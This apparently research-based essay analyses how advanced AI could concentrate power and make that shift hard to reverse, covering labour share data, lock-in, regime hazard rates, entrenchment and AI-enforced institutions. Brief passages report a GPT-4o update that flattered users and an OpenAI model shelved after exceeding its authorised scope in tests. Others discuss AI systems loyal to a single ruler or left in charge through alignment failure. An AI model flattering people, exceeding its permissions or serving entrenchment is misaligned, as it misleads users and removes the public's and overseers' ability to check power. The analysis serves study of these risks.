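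A demand for power would be different, because a president who accepted defeat in an election would lose his office however rich the country was. So people might get generous payments for the same reason that Gulf citizens do, and have just as much trouble getting a say in who rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to lose less by rolling back civil liberties once ordinary people contribute less. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds a more immediate danger, that the enormous sums AI companies invest give them a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. Both arguments suggest that voters in an established democracy would have to rely more on judges, officials and soldiers to uphold election results, and AI may be replacing some of those people too. Neither argument shows that votes would stop working in such a country.

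AI might also help citizens to organise. A tenants' group could use it to read leases, write to every household in its own language and find out which neighbours would join a rent strike. Easy communication already helps. In September 2025, after protests brought down Nepal's government, young people organised on the chat platform Discord and held a poll there on who should be interim leader. The army also mattered, because it chose to broker a new government instead of saving the old one.

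Better organisation raises p, the chance that enough people act together, but does little to raise what those in power would lose. In the example with σ at 2, the share of income owners would lose in a walkout falls from 60 to 13 per cent, so p would have to be 4.6 times as high to make up for it. A movement that had a 10 per cent chance of getting everybody to act would need a 46 per cent chance, which good software might conceivably achieve. One that started at 30 per cent would need 138 per cent, which is impossible. Those in power would also have AI, and Hadshar expects rich people to be able to afford much more of it.

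### What had changed by late 2026

American workers now receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. A year later, The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported 53.0 per cent. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) gives the average for the decade as about 55.6 per cent. On a different measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers' pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income.

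These figures are less precise than they look. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure for the spring than The Tribune's record low for the summer, so the Bureau had evidently revised the spring figure upwards. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies a revised figure of about 53.4 per cent. That revision, of more than half a percentage point, is over half the size of the whole year's fall.

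AI probably explains little of the fall so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind it mostly to a decade of earlier automation, slower hiring after firms overhired following the pandemic, and capital spending, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). The measured labour share can also fall without machines replacing people, because companies charge higher markups or housing earns more. Hourly pay after inflation was 1.0 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. The table shows pay rising and the labour share falling when σ is 2, but such a small change could easily have other causes.

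The best-known evidence that AI has already hurt some workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records from ADP, a large payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs.

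Other researchers found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of Danish workers about chatbots to official records, and found that chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. These results are compatible with the Stanford findings, since a group as small as young programmers can do badly without moving a national average. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut hiring at about the same time, so AI may not be the whole reason for the gap.

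These studies also appeared when few American firms were using AI, so a large effect on the whole labour market would have been surprising. In mid-2025, fewer than one in ten told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services, up from about one in twenty-five in autumn 2023.

None of this amounts to a clear loss of leverage. About 3.4 million Americans quit their jobs in September 2026, according to The Tribune, more than twice as many as employers laid off, and people seldom quit unless they expect to find other work. But hiring was weak, with only 29,000 jobs added that month, according to UA.News, though tighter immigration policy may be part of the reason. Workers have had some success when they have used their leverage over AI itself. American screenwriters won rules by striking in 2023 that barred studios from using AI to generate original content in their place.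 Ramamurti cautions in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that the screenwriters are an exception. Only 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and membership is particularly low in the industries most exposed to AI.

National statistics may be slow to show a loss of leverage, because they record what people earn and not what would happen if they refused to cooperate. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. If companies came to supply a third of a rich country's revenue, roughly the share that oil supplies in Norway, the revenue argument would start to apply. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become.

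The effects of strikes would measure workers' leverage more directly. If a walkout by a thousand call-centre workers closed a bank's phone lines in 2023 but customers hardly noticed a similar one in 2027, those workers would have lost leverage even if their pay had risen. For governments, the equivalent measure is the number of people who have to agree before an order takes effect. If a tax office froze someone's bank account without any official looking at the case, it would have removed one person who could have refused, and wage and employment figures would not show that change.

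## What it means for a shift of power to be irreversible

A tax office that has replaced its officials with software could hire officials again, but it might never do so, and the new officials might not be able to fix what had gone wrong in the meantime. People use "irreversible" to describe any of these obstacles, so the claim that concentrated power would be hard to reverse can mean at least four things.

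### Four meanings

Some changes are impossible to undo. Nobody could have put Nicholas II back on the Russian throne after July 1918, because the Bolsheviks had shot him. But Russia could still have had a tsar, since some of his relatives had escaped abroad. In most shifts of power, a particular ruler or parliament may be gone for good, but people can set up something similar as long as there are people left to do it.

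Other changes are possible to undo but too expensive. If a ministry replaced 4,000 caseworkers with software ten years ago, hiring new ones at £40,000 each would cost £160 million a year, and few people who had done the job would be left to train them. If the software costs £5 million, finance ministers may never agree to go back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes the term "reversibility threshold" for the point beyond which ordinary institutions can no longer rebuild human skills, because AI would always be a better use of the money. The threshold would depend on how fast AI improves, how much work institutions have handed over and how widely people have lost the skills. Nobody has estimated it for a real institution.

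A change that is easy to undo can also last because the people who could undo it don't want to. British MPs could replace the country's voting system with an ordinary Act of Parliament. But a party with a majority won it under the existing system, so it seldom has much interest in a new one.

Finally, people may undo a shift of power too late to repair the harm. The Khmer Rouge governed Cambodia for less than four years before the Vietnamese army drove them out in January 1979. By then between 1.5 and 2 million people had died.

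The argument for settling policy early requires only that people would be unlikely to undo the shift, not that they would be unable to. The difficulty of a reversal matters because it makes one less likely. If the public had one chance in twenty of regaining its influence within fifty years, most of today's adults would never get it back, even if a reversal were possible throughout. Harm that outlasts its cause is a separate reason to act early, and would be a good one even if every dictatorship fell as quickly as the Khmer Rouge did.

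It also matters who undoes a shift of power. A dictator who gets tired of ruling may call a free election, which would give the public its power back. But the public would have had no leverage over him and would have had to wait for as long as he liked.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world locks in at a particular moment if a well-informed observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. This imaginary observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours, so she knows how they usually develop, but she cannot predict the weather. Before a coup, she might give a country an equal chance of ending up under any of five forms of government. If she gives a 95 per cent chance to rule by one family after the coup, the form of government has locked in, even though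 the family might still fall.

They preferred this to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020), under which lock-in happens when key features of civilisation become "almost impossible to change". Applying Ord's definition requires saying who is unable to change them. Suppose a president controls an army of machines and could resign by signing a letter, but never will. She could easily change the government and nobody else could, so it is unclear whether the definition covers her case.

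Under the observer's definition, the country's form of government has locked in if the observer is nearly certain that the president will stay and that the same kind of rule will continue after her, regardless of what she could do. It has not locked in if she will die one day and nobody can guess who or what will follow, even if she rules for forty years. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that their definition treats a rash decision to fix one person's views for ever in the same way as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

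The philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but would rather use a different term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can leave, whereas his main cases include rulers who could change course but won't. He also sees problems with defining lock-in as a state that is likely to persist. For example, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world might matter permanently, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically several times.

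An event therefore creates "persistent path-dependence" if it could easily have gone differently, its effects will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and those effects predictably make the future better or worse. The president's takeover meets these conditions if it might well have failed, her kind of rule will probably last that long, and that rule is predictably worse than what the country would otherwise have had.

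The two definitions can lead to different conclusions if she has not made up her mind. If there is an even chance that she will restore an elected parliament after thirty years, the observer still cannot say how the country will be governed in the long run, so nothing has locked in. MacAskill would probably count the takeover anyway. He accepts that a world dictator might later give up power, but considers the dictatorship a path-dependent event because it makes permanent rule more likely. His definition seems slightly more useful for judging policy, since a society has good reason to prevent an event that halves its chance of staying democratic.

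Neither definition is easy to apply. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, concedes that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps the older word because people grasp it quickly. The founder also finds even a precise definition extremely hard to put into practice. This is partly because both definitions concern the very long run, and nobody can check a forecast for the year 50,000. For public leverage, it makes more sense to ask how likely a shift of power is to last for a period that matters to people now, say fifty years.

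### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that an arrangement ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. A dictatorship with a constant hazard of 5 per cent has a 0.95ⁿ chance of lasting n years. The median such dictatorship would last about 13.5 years, while about 8 per cent would last fifty years and 0.6 per cent would last a century. With a hazard of 1 per cent, the median would be 69 years.

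Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that if the hazard, or the chance of ending in a given year, is constant, the expected time remaining doesn't depend on the time already passed. A dictatorship with a constant hazard could expect to last as much longer in its fortieth year as on its first day. Rulers who want to stay in power for centuries therefore need a hazard that is very low from the start or one that falls over time.

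MacAskill thinks a regime's chance of losing power could fall over time. He imagines the leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, after the speed at which a rocket no longer falls back to Earth. He thinks someone could probably achieve it already, given how soon AGI may arrive.

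The leaders would not need to have planned all this. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime that gradually becomes more stable does not need to commit all the resources or have all the technology at the start, or even know yet what it wants to preserve.

MacAskill gives no figure for "very likely", but 90 per cent seems a fair reading. Ten spells, starting at 10 years and doubling each time, add up to 10,230 years, so about 35 per cent of such regimes (0.9¹⁰) would last more than 10,000 years. None would last for ever, because a tenth of those left would fall in each further spell. But if the rulers also halved their chance of failure each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, those chances would never add up to more than 20 per cent, and about 81 per cent of the regimes would never fall.

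| Regimes still in power | 10% fail every ten years | 10% fail in each spell, and spells double in length | Spells double in length, and the chance of failure halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After 70 years | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| After 1,270 years | about 1 in 650,000 | 48% | 81% |
| After 10,230 years | practically none | 35% | 81% |
| For ever | none | none | 81% |

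The three columns are identical after ten years, so someone studying the regimes then could not tell from their survival which would be gone within a few centuries and which would probably never fall.

The chance of surviving until a given time is e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards up to then (strictly, the area under the hazard curve). Ord notes that something has a chance of lasting for ever only if H stays below some limit. If 10 per cent of regimes fail in every spell, each spell adds about 0.105 to H, so H grows without limit. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves each spell, H never exceeds about 0.21, and the chance of lasting for ever is e^(−0.21), or about 0.81. Anyone who calls a regime permanent is therefore assuming that its hazards will keep falling fast enough for ever, and no number of years in power can prove that.

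That assumption would fail if even a small hazard never went away. If a war or natural disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bringing down the regimes in the last column, only 23 per cent of them would last 1,270 years, and about three in 100,000 would last 10,230. The philosopher Christian Tarsney calls outside shocks that wipe out a lasting difference "exogenous nullifying events", according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work. MacAskill and Finnveden and colleagues think that a sufficiently advanced and dominant power could prevent nearly all of them. If that is wrong, claims about millions of years fail, but claims about fifty years are hardly affected, because shocks this rare would end only about 5 per cent of regimes in that time.

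Escape velocity could also prolong arrangements that most people would welcome. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill imagines that the leading country pauses AI development for a month, finds it needs more time to think, and extends the pause by another month, then by several more. One reader replied that people who oppose a long pause would then have a reason to oppose a short one.

### Survivors are not always getting stronger

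Old dictatorships may fall less often than young ones only because the fragile ones fall early, so the pattern does not by itself show that dictators tighten their grip over time. Suppose 50 fragile dictatorships each have a constant 10 per cent chance of falling every year, and 50 sturdy ones have a constant 1 per cent chance. The average chance of falling is 5.5 per cent in the first year. After twenty years, about 6 fragile and 41 sturdy dictatorships are left, and the average has dropped to 2.2 per cent.

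Ord shows that a thing's survival can give observers reason to expect it to last longer even as it gets weaker, because they learn that it was probably sturdy to begin with. Escape velocity requires rulers to be making themselves more secure, so a falling average hazard among surviving regimes is weak evidence for it.

In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, the political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes democracies that survive because they have consolidated from those that survive because circumstances happen to be favourable. His *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) looks for a point in a democracy's life after which its risk of breaking down drops sharply and stays low. It finds such a point for military coups but not for takeovers by leaders already in office. A country may therefore face little risk of a coup while the risk of a takeover by its president is as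 high as ever.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI systems. Variance measures how far apart the possible outcomes are. If people scored possible futures in points and the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, was 30 points, the variance would be 30², or 900. Reducing the variance by a third would leave 600, which is a standard deviation of about 24.5 points, so most of the spread would remain.

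The estimate is the expected reduction in variance, about a third. It could mean that a third of the variance is sure to go, or that there is a one-in-three chance that everything will be settled and otherwise nothing will. It is not a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship, since a durable liberal constitution would also reduce the variance.

MacAskill's estimate of a third rests on several judgements. He cites Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would cause explosive technological and industrial growth, and that this would probably leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. He lists technologies that could help rulers keep control, and he expects some rulers to use them because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves. These judgements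 make a substantial fall in variance plausible, but he does not show why they imply a third rather than, say, a tenth or a half.

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but he compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins although the ball always settles. The comparison shows that flux can stop, but a roulette ball stops because of friction, and his critics dispute whether society has anything like friction. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, had already criticised similar claims in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. It describes as contentious the claims that society is relatively easy to shape at present, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. The newer estimate depends less on that historical pattern because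 it relies mostly on technologies that do not exist yet, which also means that the historical record can do little to test it.

The case for protecting public leverage does not depend on this estimate. A dictatorship with a constant 1 per cent chance of falling each year would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, even though it would certainly fall eventually and the far future might be much the same as if it had never existed.

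### Judging a particular shift

A president might take command of the national police away from a ministry and give it to an AI system that her own office controls. To judge whether the country could reverse this, an assessor should first identify who would be able to do it. Parliament could pass a law, a court could rule against her, the next president could hand the police back, or officers could refuse to follow the system's orders. The assessor should note which of them could act against her wishes, because reversibility does the public little good if only the president can reverse the change.

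Parliament would need a majority, judges prepared to uphold the new law, engineers who could take over the system, and enough trained officers to police the country while the system was switched off. Lacking any one of these might be enough to stop Parliament.

The assessor can then check how quickly these means are disappearing. If 20,000 officers could work without the system when it was introduced and only 5,000 could six years later, the number has halved every three years. If the country needs at least 4,000, it has about one more year to act, regardless of public opinion. The deadline comes when the first necessary means runs out, and it may pass unnoticed. MacAskill similarly expects that the point of no return could come well before rulers have the technology to hold power indefinitely.

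The assessor next considers the base rate, which is how often and how soon people have reversed comparable shifts. The comparisons have to be close. Svolik's results suggest that a country's record of avoiding coups would be a poor guide here, because this president already holds office. If there are no good comparisons, the assessor can make a rough first guess using a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which Ord describes. If something has lasted n years and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will end in the next year is 1/(n + 2), or 10 per cent after eight years. In this case the assessor also knows that the number of officers who could replace the system is falling, which is a reason to guess lower.

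Evidence that the country has passed a point of no return is the hardest to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that failure to recover by some date does not show that a loss is permanent, and that anyone who claims it is must explain why the realistic ways back are closed. Ten years without a reversal would therefore prove little, especially if nobody had tried. Much stronger evidence would be that the police system kept taking orders from the president's office after parliament had passed a law forbidding this and the courts had upheld it.

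By then the evidence would be too late to be of much use, but a drill could provide some earlier. The government could switch the system off in one city for a week to see whether human officers could manage without it. If they could not, the country would know what it had to rebuild while it still had people who could teach the job. If the president's office refused to allow the drill, that would be some evidence that parliament would struggle to regain control of the police.

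## How concentrated power keeps itself in place, and what AI would change

A president who wants to keep control of the police system can refuse the drill, choose the judges who would hear a complaint about it, and pay for advertisements that praise it. None of this requires advanced AI. Political scientists call it entrenchment when people use their power to make losing it less likely. Rulers and large companies have always done this, and most of them lost power anyway. AI could change that by making the old methods work better or by removing what used to bring rulers down.

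### Entrenchment without AI

People who write the rules can write them in their own favour. Suppose that 100 voters live in five districts of 20, and that a party with only 33 supporters draws the boundaries. It can put 11 supporters in each of three districts, win each by 11 votes to 9, and take a majority of the seats. It can then draw the boundaries for the next election too.

Money also brings influence, which can bring in more money. A dominant company can pay lobbyists, offer jobs to retiring regulators, and stop rivals from growing. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* lists some of the usual ways monopolies do this: they buy potential rivals, use predatory pricing (selling at a loss until competitors give up), and design products that customers find hard to leave. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to strengthen the link between money and power. Today,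 a billionaire who wants 10,000 people to work on a project has to find them, persuade them and coordinate them. With advanced AI, the billionaire could copy one system 10,000 times, given enough computing power.

Repression frightens people, but it also stops them from finding out how many others would join them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this can matter in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose that 100 officials dislike an order. One will refuse it whatever happens, another will refuse once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up refusing. But if the ruler makes the second official slightly more reluctant by promoting her, so that she waits for two colleagues to refuse instead of one, the first official refuses alone and the other 99 comply.

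Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains why such advantages grow. In a process with increasing returns, each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive or more likely. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the share of red rises from 50 to 67 per cent. After a hundred draws, each further draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles at a level that nobody could have predicted at the start.

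Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. Whoever wins an early conflict can use public authority to change the rules, and voters find it much harder to tell whether a policy has failed than shoppers do to tell whether a product has. Open conflict may fade as power becomes more unequal, because the losers stop trying. He still expects change to continue, but within limits that last only until something weakens whatever keeps the arrangement going.

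### What has usually brought rulers down

Svolik counted how dictators fell in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Between 1946 and 2008, 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
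| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These figures leave out leaders who died of natural causes or stepped down under the rules. A leader's fall also may not give the public any power, since one general often replaces another. Still, the figures suggest that dictators have had more to fear from their own colleagues than from crowds.

AI could protect a ruler from his colleagues, because he would need fewer of them and could use software to read the messages of those he kept. This would work only if the AI systems took orders from him alone and nobody else could alter them. That would be hard to arrange, because somebody has to train the systems, replace the chips and keep the passwords. A head of computing who can change an army's instructions is at least as dangerous to him as a general. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AI systems loyal to the regime could eventually do all of these jobs.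 The ruler would still have to survive the years in which people did them.

Soldiers often decide whether a coup or an uprising succeeds. An automated army would free a ruler from depending on them only if it could do their work and obeyed him. Conscripts decide individually whether to obey, but 10,000 copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice. If a parliament had a say in their training, they might all refuse an illegal order, leaving the ruler without an army.

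Every ruler eventually dies, but 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI systems could permanently preserve a dead dictator's values. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Medicine might also stop ageing, or rulers might choose the values of later generations so that nobody would want to rebel.

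All of this is conjecture, and death may matter less than it seems to. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. Finnveden and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, according to which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. These claims are compatible, because a regime can outlive its founder and still change its ideology. Abolishing death would probably do little for a typical dictator over the next fifty years, but it could matter a great deal over centuries.

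Rulers also fall when they run out of money to pay their supporters. Revenue from AI could prevent this, but only if the economy worked well under the ruler's control. Dictators often make bad decisions because their subordinates tell them what they want to hear, and AI advisers could do the same. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. The update's training had relied too much on users' approval, and the model flattered them excessively. A ruler with such an adviser might not learn of a failed harvest until food ran short.

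New technology has repeatedly shifted power to new groups. Finnveden and colleagues mention the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. They argue that this source of change would end once people had invented all the major technologies, and that it could end earlier if one group were so dominant that no invention could help a weak group overtake it. But before that point, AI would probably bring many inventions in a short time. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a single year could bring a lot of turmoil. A ruler would first have to survive that turmoil or control it.

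Foreign rivals can threaten a regime by invading or by being richer and freer. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously better off. AI would remove this threat only if a single state or alliance dominated the world, or if defence became so easy that nobody could attack anyone else.

Strikes and uprisings are the only item on the list for which there is already evidence about AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The systems were far weaker than advanced AI, and people still did the policing. However, the study concerns local protests in a state that was already strong, so it does not show that cameras could save a government whose own police had turned against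 it.

### An institution that AI enforces

Finnveden and colleagues describe how one institution could combine most of these protections. Suppose a world government has far more economic and military power than anyone else and wants its constitution to last forever.

The government would first need a precise record of what the constitution means, because later readers of a written text can disagree about cases its drafters never imagined. It could store an AI system that had questioned the drafters about thousands of such cases. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court has a question.

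Keeping the record intact is the easy part. If each of three copies has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and a computer goes with the majority, the result will be wrong about 1 time in 3,400. With five copies, it will be wrong about 1 time in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the government would keep copies on different continents, where no single earthquake could destroy them all.

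The government would also need AI systems that actually pursued the constitution's goals while they ran the courts, the police and the army. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the government would face a relatively simple version, because it could make do with systems about as capable as people and take its time testing them. These systems would not have to outperform less reliable ones, which the government could ban.

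AI systems that were loyal at first might change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the government could restart the original copy for every important decision, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and put hard cases to a vote among many copies. Voting corrects random mistakes but not those that every copy makes for the same reason, and copies with the same training would probably share many mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could deal with the remaining risk by keeping its systems away from troublesome arguments, or even by halting progress in philosophy and technology.

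Finally, the government would have to stop anyone from building a rival power. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having a separate AI system watch each of the world's eight billion people all year would cost about $700 trillion, more than six times what the world produces in a year. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slower rate, the annual cost would fall to about $19 trillion after twenty years. Watching only the 10,000 officers, officials and organisers most able to threaten a ruler would cost less than $900 million a year, even at the 2022 price.

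Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about the storage and the defence than about alignment and drift, and events in 2026 support that caution. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in tests. A dictator who handed his army to a system like that might lose power to it, but the public might not get that power back. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a failure to solve alignment would more probably leave AI systems in charge than return the world to ordinary politics.

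The other condition, having no strong rivals, may be less strict than it looks. MacAskill points out that a single country could set up such an institution within its own borders, and that two countries could bind each other with a treaty that their AI systems enforced, if each could inspect the other's systems. A ruler who only wanted to last fifty years could also skip most of the precautions. But nobody has built even a small version, so the case for the whole design is theoretical.

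### Could anyone keep a lead?

A world government of this kind could grow out of one country's lead in AI if the lead kept widening. Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. When two economies both grow by 5 per cent a year, the larger stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work could change this, because a country could turn its output into more machine workers, which would produce more output, and so on. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. He uses the formula

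Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. Suppose that one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, and that k is 0.001, so that they initially grow by about 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
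| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so actual growth would have to slow down at some point. The argument holds only if that slowdown comes late. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leading country to pull away, because they then grow as one large economy and the leader has to produce more than half of the world's output. The United States produces about a quarter, or one-third as much as all other countries combined. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share rose eightfold. A similar rise would take American output from one-third of everyone else's to eight-thirds, or about 73 per cent of the world total, close to the 70 per cent that Davidson suggests.

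Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single published graph made similar systems much easier for others to build. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and engineers can reverse-engineer robots. American AI would also earn the most by running factories wherever they already stand. If it told workers in Germany how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop copying. He thinks this might happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips, or if a small group had seized power in the leading country.

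One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. Spies could then no longer get them by bribing engineers, but customers could still study what the company sells.

Lawyers and economists have had a similar argument about companies. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, such as a railway line. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend toward natural monopoly, because these models cost a great deal to train and little to run. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise described parts of the AI industry as monopolies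 or oligopolies.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that matching an existing model costs much less than being the first to reach its quality. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research behind the model, though Goldstein and Salib note that others can now use that research for free. They also doubt that a company with more users will keep extending its lead by collecting their data, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. And in 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention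 behind today's language models, yet newcomers overtook it.

Goldstein and Salib put followers about six months behind. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, so the gap in that example was 21 months. Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put open models about a year behind in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024). A year later, it put the average gap at about three months.

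In late 2026, the best closed models scored clearly higher than the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis in late September with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other open models with 45 and 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The order at the top changes quickly. Three weeks earlier, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tied for first place with 53 points. Index points do not convert neatly into a lead in months, and such comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model.

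A developer that stays the same number of months behind the leader can also fall further behind in capability. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If AI systems doing AI research cut the doubling time to one month, the same developer could handle tasks only 1/64 as long. A six-month lead may therefore give the leader enough time to attempt a power grab, even if it is too brief for the leader to overcharge customers for long.

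Low prices would not give the public much say either. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at profit margins of about 1 per cent. Customers would benefit, and the companies' owners might get only a modest share of the world's wealth. But four boards would still run services worth 6 per cent of the world economy, and Goldstein and Salib themselves call such companies immensely powerful. They also leave chips and cloud computing out of their main analysis and agree that those markets look more concentrated. A company that could refuse to sell chips to the four AI companies might have power over all of them.

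Davidson therefore disagrees with Goldstein and Salib less than their titles suggest. In both accounts, copying erodes a lead, and the recent record supports this. Probably only a government, or a company that stopped selling its best systems, could make a lead last.

### Keeping the public in the dark

People can use their leverage only if they notice that they need to. In the inequality p × L > C, hiding a power grab lowers p, the chance that enough people act together, without changing L, the damage they could do. Rulers can therefore use this method while they still depend on the public, long before AI can do most people's work.

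80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of its three routes to extreme power concentration and tentatively suggests four ways it could happen. Companies and governments may keep their most capable systems secret. Change may come too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may rely on AI advisers that are biased towards the companies that built them. And those with the most computing power could run persuasion campaigns, even a separate one for each member of Congress.

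There is good evidence that rulers can hide the kind of information that matters. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts compared Chinese social media posts before and after censors removed some of them. The censors left up much harsh criticism of the government and concentrated on removing posts about events that might bring people together in the street, even when the posts supported the government. This is like hiding the first official's refusal from the second in Granovetter's example.

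A government may be able to keep many people uninformed without secrecy, because they do not look for political news even when they can get it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. Students whom the researchers also encouraged to read it for a while kept doing so, and their beliefs changed substantially.

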